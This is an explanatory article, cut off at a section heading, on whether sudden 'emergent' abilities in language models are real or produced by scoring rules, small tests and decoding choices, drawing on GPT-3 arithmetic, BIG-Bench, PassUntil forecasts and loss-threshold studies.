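# When sharp behavioral transitions in language models are artifacts of measurement

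## What a sharp transition is and how measurement can create one

A large language model is a computer program that predicts and generates text. Researchers study how a model behaves by varying one thing, called the control variable, and recording what changes. The control variable may be the model's size, the amount of training, the wording of the prompt (the text a user gives the model), how randomly the model picks its words, or the strength of an intervention on its internal workings. In some experiments, the recorded behavior barely changes over most of the control variable's range and then changes a great deal within a small part of it. Researchers call this a sharp transition, an emergent ability or a phase transition. The last term comes from physics, where it means an abrupt change in a system's collective state, as when water freezes.

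Some of these jumps happen in the model itself. Others come from how researchers scored the answers, or from how few answers they collected, and disappear when researchers measure the same model differently. Telling the two apart requires a rough understanding of what a language model computes and how researchers turn its output into a point on a graph.

### What a language model computes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are rare. For example, the city name "Leiden" becomes two tokens, "Lei" and "den" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Logits can take any value, so a function called the softmax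 converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

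To generate text, a decoding procedure uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next position. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the four-word example it would produce "all" in about 44 of 100 attempts. Dividing every logit by a temperature, T, before the softmax makes sampling less random when T is below 1 and more random when T is above 1. In the example, T = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, T = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and T = 10 lowers it to 0.27, close to an even draw. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

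Often only two outcomes matter: the right token or the wrong one, a refusal or an answer. Let d be the logit of one outcome minus the logit of the other. The softmax then reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where p is the probability of the outcome whose logit comes first in the subtraction. At T = 1, d is also the log-odds of that outcome, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When d is zero the two outcomes are equally likely, and each further unit of d multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Plotted against d, the probability traces an S: nearly flat close to 0, steepest at one half, nearly flat again close to 1, and steeper throughout the middle when the temperature is low. For "all" against "the", d is 0.3, which makes p equal to 0.57 at T = 1 and 0.95 at T = 0.1.

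The logits depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which start out random. During training, an algorithm runs the network over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of 2.53. Developers save copies of the parameters along the way, and each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that researchers can test. A model's size is its number of parameters; GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters, so the same recipe with a different seed gives a different model.

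Average loss falls smoothly as language models grow. In the early scaling law that van Duijn and colleagues recount, loss on unseen text is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so each doubling in size lowers it by about 5 percent. If the quantity that training reduces falls so evenly with size, it is puzzling that an ability to add numbers or answer questions in Persian should appear suddenly.

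### The 2022 definition and three meanings of "sudden"

The current debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a plot of performance against scale, scores stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and are well above chance afterwards. They called this pattern a phase transition, and traced the general idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

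One of their cases was Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suspected the cause was the model's architecture or training objective. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the GPT-3 results that scaling up could not help.

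The paper has been cited more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence* (2025). Researchers soon began using "emergent" more loosely. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists studies that apply the word to any ability that nobody explicitly trained into the model, such as analogical reasoning, whether or not it appeared suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the original definition depends on the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the model. If researchers had only ever built large models, the same abilities would have been there from the start and nobody would have called them emergent.

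"Sudden" can also mean several things that call for different evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, distinguished sharpness from unpredictability, but sharpness itself needs to be divided further.

A change is steep if it is large, continuous, and happens over a short range of the control variable. Testing enough models within that range gives points that form a curve.

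A discontinuity is a jump whose height does not shrink however finely one samples the control variable. This is a much stronger claim than a steep curve, and most published plots cannot support it. When Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the GPT-3 family, OpenAI offered four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. With a gap that wide, one cannot tell a steep curve from a discontinuity.

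A change is unpredictable if the earlier data points gave no basis for forecasting it. This depends on the model and on what the forecaster measured, but not on how abrupt the change is. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water turns to steam at a known temperature, and a slow drift can be unpredictable if nobody recorded the right quantity.

Authors do not always make clear which of these they mean. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do so in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. They use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in a model's behavior or internals, without assuming it is discontinuous.

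### From the model to the plotted curve

A curve in a paper is the end of a chain. At the start is an underlying quantity, some graded property of the model such as the probability of the correct token. A scoring rule turns that quantity, or the text that results from it, into marks. Researchers apply the rule to a finite sample of questions, answers and training runs, and then plot the averages. Distortion can enter at several places:

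- A scoring rule that gives credit only for a perfect answer can turn steady progress into a leap, which is what Schaeffer and his co-authors argue happened with GPT-3's arithmetic.
- A test with n scored items cannot register a difference smaller than 1/n, and a single training run per model size can pass off the luck of one seed as an effect of size.
- Near the floor or the ceiling of a scale, real differences between models hardly show.
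- Greedy decoding turns a slight shift in probability, from just under one half to just over it, into a complete change of output.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the scoring step mathematically. Let a hidden score z grow with model scale s as z = a log s + b, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and let the benchmark report 1 if z exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, although z rises smoothly. Real tests contain many questions, and if the hidden score varies between them, the benchmark reports the share of questions above τ, which can rise smoothly. How steeply it rises depends on how much the questions differ. If they are all about equally hard, they cross the threshold at nearly the same scale, and the share still rises abruptly.

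*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives an everyday example. An athlete in training jumps a little higher every week. A graph of the jump height rises smoothly, but a graph of how often the athlete clears a one-meter hurdle shoots up within a few weeks.

Wei and his co-authors had themselves warned that exact match, which gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise, might make accumulating small gains look like emergence. They also checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were stuck near chance. But they thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because similar jumps appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label and an answer can't be partly right.

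### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, seven models of increasing size receive the same harmful request, and each either refuses or complies. The log-odds of complying rise by exactly 2 from each model to the next, so the underlying change is even by construction. The formula above, with T = 1, gives the probabilities.

| Model | Log-odds of complying | Probability of complying | Complies under greedy decoding | Average number of compliant answers in 20 samples |
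|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | tie | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 19.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.998 | 1 | 19.95 |

Under greedy decoding, the first three models never comply and the last three always do. Adding models in between does not smooth out this jump. As the log-odds rise from −0.1 to +0.1, the probability of complying rises only from 0.475 to 0.525, but the greedy result changes from 0 to 1. The decoding rule therefore creates a real discontinuity in the greedy score for this one request.

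Sampling is better but still misleads when compliance is rare. Twenty samples from the smallest model will all be refusals 95 percent of the time, and twenty from the second model will all be refusals 70 percent of the time. In about two experiments out of three, both models score zero, so the plot starts flat even though the second model is seven times as likely to comply as the first. Zero out of twenty is also weak evidence of safety, because a model that complied with 14 percent of such requests would still produce that result about one time in twenty. A tester would need roughly 1,200 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the smallest model comply even once.

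A forecaster who had tested only the first three models would make different predictions depending on which column they used. The log-odds of −6, −4 and −2 lie on a straight line that correctly predicts zero for the fourth model. The probabilities of 0.002, 0.018 and 0.12 rise at an increasing rate, but a straight line through the last two predicts 0.22 for the fourth model, less than half the true value. The greedy results are all 0, so the natural forecast for the fourth model is also 0.

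The change in behavior is real. Between the third model and the fifth, the chance of a harmful answer rises from about one in eight to almost nine in ten, and anyone who uses the fifth model will notice. The rise is steep in probability but perfectly even in log-odds, so its steepness partly reflects the choice of scale. The measurement added the discontinuity and the impression that nothing had been happening beforehand.

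The example also assumes its conclusion, since the log-odds rise evenly by design, which they may not do in real models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports capabilities that arrive sharply even in the probability of the correct token, at points that vary with the random seed. A steep rise in probability is not decisive by itself, because probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, but a scoring rule would not produce variation between seeds.

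### Why the question matters for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of the practical work relies on extrapolation. Developers test small models before training large ones, and early checkpoints before a run ends, hoping to catch problems while they are still mild. This approach would fail if a dangerous behavior increased suddenly and unforeseeably. Barez and colleagues write that if a small increase in scale or training time can bring a new capability, then tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model, and scaling laws from smaller models offer limited insight into larger ones. Wei and colleagues had already extended their argument from abilities to risks that might appear only in future models, such as inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content.

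Governments have the same worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, says that specific capabilities emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, which makes planning hard. It also says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are.

Part of that disagreement is about measurement. If the early part of a curve is flat only because the test was too coarse, a finer test would have given warning. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a finer measure. It estimates the probability that the model produces the unwanted behavior on each of many prompts, then uses the highest of those probabilities to forecast behavior so rare that a small test would record no failures.

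Better scoring may not be enough to predict new abilities. Windows on Theory points out that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require every step in a series to succeed, and that nobody may know which steps to measure until a model has solved the task. A developer could therefore predict the next model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do.

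## GPT-3 arithmetic: exact-match scoring and small tests

Arithmetic was the standard example of an emergent ability in the early 2020s. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 models of several sizes a few solved problems followed by a new one. They described a "significant jump" between the 13-billion-parameter model and the 175-billion-parameter model. The largest model solved every two-digit addition, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the smaller models' accuracy on three-digit addition as 1 percent at 6 billion parameters and 8 percent at 13 billion.

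These are exact-match scores, so an answer with one wrong digit scores zero, just as a random string would. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden rise came from this scoring rule combined with tests that had too few problems, and that the models were improving gradually.

### From a smooth loss to a late rise

Their derivation starts from a loss per token that falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

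loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so that probability is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with the same probability p, and its errors are independent. An exact match then needs L successes in a row:

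exact match ≈ p^L

An alternative score is the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to substitute, insert or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If one ignores insertions and deletions, each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected distance is

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For a five-token answer, the two scores compare as follows.

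| Probability of each correct token, p | Exact match, p^5 | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each row has one fewer wrong token than the row above. The first reduction raises the exact-match score by 3 percentage points, and the last raises it by 42.

Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of model size, and there the effect of answer length is a little different from what the table suggests. Substituting the formula for p into p^L and taking logarithms twice gives

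log(−log(exact match)) = log L + α log(N/c)

This is a straight line in log N whose slope does not depend on L, so a longer answer moves the whole curve towards larger models without making it steeper. The curve looks sudden because it is lopsided. It rises from zero extremely slowly, and a longer answer pushes more of that flat stretch into the range of sizes that researchers test.

The curve's steepness depends on α. The three accuracies for three-digit addition imply an α of about −0.8 between the first two models and −0.9 between the last two. At those values, each doubling of model size cuts the loss on digits by more than 40 percent, whereas the average loss on text falls by only about 5 percent. If the loss on digits fell that slowly, going from 8 to 80 percent accuracy would take a model tens of trillions of times larger. The scoring rule can therefore explain why the curve starts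 flat, but something else has to explain why GPT-3 improved so much faster on digits than on text in general. Wei and colleagues had similarly written in 2022 that all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer does not explain why performance on the intermediate steps rises above chance.

### Rescoring the same answers

To test the idea, Schaeffer and his co-authors collected answers from the four GPT-3 models OpenAI then offered, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two solved examples and asked the model to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump with model size.

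The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance and reported that performance improved smoothly with model size. Only the scoring had changed, so it must account for the difference between the two graphs. Longer answers also needed more edits, roughly in proportion to their length, as L(1 − p) predicts.

A second test kept exact-match scoring but added newly generated problems. Even the smallest model then scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

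### What a score of zero can hide

A test with n problems can only measure accuracy in steps of 1/n, so adding problems improves its resolution. If a model's digit errors are independent and it gets each of five digits right with probability p = 0.3, its true exact-match rate is 0.00243. The chance that it gets no answers right on a 100-item test is (1 − 0.00243)^100, or about 78 percent, and a score of zero would make it look unable to do the task at all. But about 150 of the 500 digits in those 100 answers would be correct, which is enough to estimate p with a standard error of about 2 percentage points under the same independence assumption.

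A model that fails all n items on a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 3/n. If the true rate is q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for q gives the limit of 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Zero successes in 100 items are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and zero in 2,000 with up to about 0.15 percent.

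The original GPT-3 evaluation was fairly large. OpenAI's researchers generated 2,000 problems for each arithmetic task, which gives a resolution of 0.0005. The hypothetical model above would get about five of those right, and would score zero less than 1 percent of the time. Five out of 2,000 still looks like zero on a graph that runs from 0 to 100 percent, so a reader could miss early progress that the test had detected. Longer answers soon require impractically large tests. At p = 0.3 and ten digits, a tester would need about half a million problems for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

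### The search for jumps across BIG-Bench

The GPT-3 arithmetic tests covered only one model family and one kind of task, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench to check how general the pattern was. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps caused by scoring should appear mostly under particular metrics.

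They looked for jumps with a score that the creators of BIG-Bench had introduced as "breakthroughness". For models in order of size,

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared difference between neighboring models)

with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst, and a minus sign otherwise. The score is high when most steps between neighboring models are tiny compared with the total rise. A companion score, linearity, replaces the median with the mean, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out. One large jump raises the mean but barely moves the median, so it lowers linearity and leaves breakthroughness high.

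Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. A high score only suggests a jump, so the researchers also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, had labeled by hand. Two metrics accounted for over 92 percent of the cases on that list: exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

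Berti and colleagues dispute the first of these findings. They give the cut-off for emergence as a score of 100 and consider it far too strict. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent differ by 5, 10 and 70 points. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5, which is the total rise of 85 points divided by 10, the square root of the median squared difference. Their suggestion that scores between 20 and 100 might also count would still exclude this example. For the same total rise across four models to score 100, the median step would have to be below one percentage point.

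A test too small to measure low accuracies can also inflate the score used to identify emergence. If the three smaller models get zero on such a test and the largest gets 90 percent, the median difference is zero and the score becomes infinite. A larger test of the same models would show small differences between them and give a lower score.

The hand-labeled result does not depend on a cut-off, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric. A metric that BIG-Bench applied to most of its tasks would account for most of the jumps even if the choice of metric had no effect. Schaeffer and his co-authors partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and that jumps under one metric do not appear under the others. They also warn about multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10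 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (their paper rounds this to a million), so some curves will look like jumps by chance.

A more direct test used LaMDA, a Google model family whose BIG-Bench outputs were public. The researchers rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score instead. For a question with two possible outcomes, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives to the correct one. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score, where lower is better, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score. But Berti and colleagues note that the comparison covers just three tasks, and that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown a jump under multiple-choice grade in the first place. Other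 researchers later found jumps on multiple-choice tasks that remain under the Brier score.

Finally, the Stanford team deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, but showed a jump when the score required them to classify several characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the published jumps in language models arose that way.

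### Did the arithmetic curves become smooth?

Berti and colleagues dispute that the jump disappeared, even for GPT-3. They point to irregularities in the edit-distance curves at several answer lengths. They also object that the Stanford team switched the vertical axis from linear to logarithmic when it plotted accuracy on the larger test. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 1 to 10 percent takes up as much space as a rise from 10 to 100 percent, so the curve looks more even. Accuracy still rises from under 10 percent in the smaller models to near 100 percent in the largest. Their survey adds that the Stanford team gave no error bounds or statistical test for the claimed match between the mathematical model and the data.

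Both sides are partly right, because "smooth" can describe either where accuracy starts or how gradually it rises. The larger test showed that small models scored above zero, which undermines the idea that the ability was absent and then switched on, but the later rise was just as steep.

Edit distance is also open to criticism because it ignores how close an answer is numerically. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrated the case for partial credit with 100 plus 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But edit distance scores 376 and 978 the same, since each is one digit away from the correct 378. Edit distance is a reasonable way to track the per-token probability in the derivation, but it is a poor measure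 of how well a model understands addition.

### The reply that only the right answer counts

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defended exact match. He argued that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. Any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary, even if it is perhaps closer than −2.591. Researchers also optimize whatever their benchmarks measure, so he thinks benchmarks should measure the behavior people care about.

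Wei did not deny that other metrics can improve smoothly. He thought such a metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He and his coauthors had reported an early improvement in loss in their 2022 paper, but could not use it to forecast when the scores would rise. He added that for some tasks, such as writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss has a sharp kink.

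He also conceded that the accuracy curve might be continuous if enough intermediate model sizes were tested. He thought this would not matter much, since a forecaster who sees only the flat part still cannot predict the rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

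Wei is right that a continuous score cannot replace the outcome people care about. A calculator that gets 90 percent of its digits right and 59 percent of its five-digit answers right is a bad calculator. But this does not support the 2022 paper's stronger claim that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. That claim depends on whether some measurement of small models can predict a large model's exact-match score, which is an empirical question. The seemingly obvious method, the formula p^L, rests on an assumption that Schaeffer and his co-authors themselves call untrue.

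### Where independence fails

The assumption is that a model is equally likely to get each token right, regardless of its other mistakes. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested this on multiplication with two sizes of Llama 2 and with Mistral-7B, which all have public parameters. They ran each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and recorded the probability it gave to the correct digit.

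When multiplying two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. One would expect the last digit to be easier, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors, while the first digit can depend on the whole calculation. The researchers suspect that the models round, treating 592 × 392 as something like 600 × 400.

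Errors in different digits were also linked. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits correctly, the probability of the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 in Llama 2-13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 in Mistral-7B, although the earlier digits aren't needed to calculate the last one.

These two departures push the exact-match score in opposite directions. Suppose a model's probabilities of getting each of five digits right are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so p^L gives 0.031, but their product is only 0.009. Now suppose a model answers half of all problems perfectly and gets every digit wrong on the other half. The average is again 0.5, but the exact-match score is also 0.5, sixteen times the p^L estimate.

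The probability of sampling a given string of tokens is exactly the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The mistake is to replace these conditional probabilities with a single average. GPT-3's accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, so this approximation was good enough to show the general pattern, but it is unreliable for calculating a particular model's exact-match score. The same caution applies to arguments about errors compounding over long solutions.

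### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by measuring the success rate directly. They agreed with Wei that changing the metric does not explain a sudden rise in the score people care about, and with the Stanford team that poor resolution hides early progress. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them are correct, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples drawn. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. With r = 1, a model whose first correct answer comes on attempt 40,000 gets a score of 0.000025 instead of zero.

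Researchers trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. On three tasks, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log N, where N is the number of parameters, was close to a straight line, as expected if loss follows a power law. The researchers fitted this trend separately for each problem, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and used it to predict the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

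| Task (model series) | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, writing code (1) | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, writing code (2) | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, a deviation of 0.05 percent. The prediction for Emoji Movie, a task often cited as emergent, was about 19 percent too high. All four predictions reach only 1.6 times beyond the largest model used in the fit, a much smaller step than GPT-3's from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Although an ordinary test would have recorded almost no successes for the smaller models, here they gave usable forecasts of the strict score itself, which is some of the evidence Wei had found missing.

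Hu and colleagues also found curves that departed from the scaling law when they tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five tasks, success rose faster and faster relative to the scaling law. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curves. With only 20 questions per task, the evidence is thin, but it fits poorly with the idea that emergence comes from having to get many steps right. The researchers proved that if each step follows its own scaling law, the combined curve bends the other way. Easy steps improve first, and the hardest step eventually limits overall success.

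They proposed instead that a model contains several internal circuits that can solve a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve that assumed two circuits fitted the data better, but it had twice as many adjustable parameters. The researchers call their own check of the hypothesis superficial. PassUntil also works only on tasks where random guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice tests.

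*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a different reason why forecasts can fail, which is that performance follows one power law up to a break and a steeper one after it. For four-digit addition, the break came at a training-set size of around 415. The researchers could extrapolate the curve only if they included training sets of at least 720, well past the break. Even with noise-free simulated data, they needed points up to 415. If a curve has a sharp break, measuring the early part more precisely will not reveal where the break is. Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that each explanation could be true for different abilities.

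### The debate in 2026

Research moved beyond GPT-3 without settling the question. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) started from the premise that pretraining loss was highly predictable but the evidence on specific abilities was much less conclusive. According to a survey by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed results from 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. However, pooling so many differently trained models could obscure thresholds that vary between model families. The survey also covers evidence for sharp transitions, including jumps that remain in validation loss and training runs that split into successes and failures depending on the random seed.

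In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The following month, Barez and colleagues concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. They recommend checking any reported jump with continuous metrics, but consider it an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

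## Multiple-choice tests: jumps that continuous scoring does not remove

Some sudden jumps remain under continuous scoring, so scoring rules do not produce all of them. The first strong evidence came from multiple-choice exams. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects, including law, computer science and US history. C-Eval is a similar exam in Chinese. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models on both exams by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. On all three measures, the models did no better than guessing for a long stretch of training, then began to improve at the same point.

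### Replacing model size with loss

Du and colleagues located that point by pretraining loss, a model's average loss during the main phase of training on general text. Most earlier plots used model size, which is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters, after training on more and better-filtered text.

The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on one curve for each of twelve tests, so a small model late in training scored about the same as a large model early in training with equal loss. On most tests, the models followed separate curves when the researchers plotted scores against training compute instead.

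On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 (a typical probability of 0.11 for the next token), then climbed gradually. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training, remained close to chance on these four tests.

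A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters, N, roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting L(N) equal to a threshold η and solving for N gives

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

For that amount of text, only models above this size do better than chance. With more training, smaller models also reach η, so the size at which an ability appears depends partly on the amount of training.

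The curves are continuous, but their slope changes abruptly at the threshold, where the MMLU score is still about 25 percent. The flat stretch is not due to too few questions, because a guessing model's score on 14,042 questions has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points. Simple extrapolation still fails at the bend, so Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

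Loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so the threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other model families. Du and colleagues could not look for a comparable threshold in the two public families they examined. Even the largest model in Pythia, an open series built for research, scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints of LLaMA.

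Later work supports the general link between loss and ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that runs of different sizes and training strategies fall on a single curve of benchmark performance against loss. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of different sizes acquired recall abilities at about the same loss, with one exception for the smallest model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that the link holds only when the pretraining data stays the same. It also cites a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably, and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

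### Why a continuous score can still bend

The Brier score improved before the threshold in Du's experiment, but that improvement does not show that the models had begun to learn the answers. With four options, the score adds up the squared error on each option. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 0.25 averages 0.75. Moving from the first habit to the second halves the error, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and Du's models scored below 0.75 only after the threshold.

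Du and colleagues interpret the Stanford team's LaMDA results the same way. In those results, the jumps in accuracy disappeared when the team used the Brier score. But if the team divided the score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect from the values in its graphs, only the largest model did better than it would have by giving every option equal probability. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then reflect probability being spread more evenly across the options.

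Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the problem with six co-authors in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They examined each step in scoring five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Scoring starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, a school science exam, the correlation between this log-probability and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which reduced that share to about 40 percent. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

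Accuracy and Brier score both depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If one wrong option gets the entire 0.6, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.72. A forecaster who knows only the 0.4 cannot predict either result. These differences do not cancel out over many questions, so the forecaster would need a separate prediction for each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and his co-authors think this might be possible, but they found that the probability on wrong options can vary by orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct one.

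A test of whether a jump survives continuous scoring therefore needs to specify the score, because continuous scores measure different things. The log-probability of the correct answer is the most predictable of them, but it can rise even when a model has learned nothing about which option is right. If the probabilities of A, B, C and D each rise from 0.01 to 0.24, the log-probability of the correct letter rises by 3.2 while accuracy stays at chance.

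### Learning to answer with a letter

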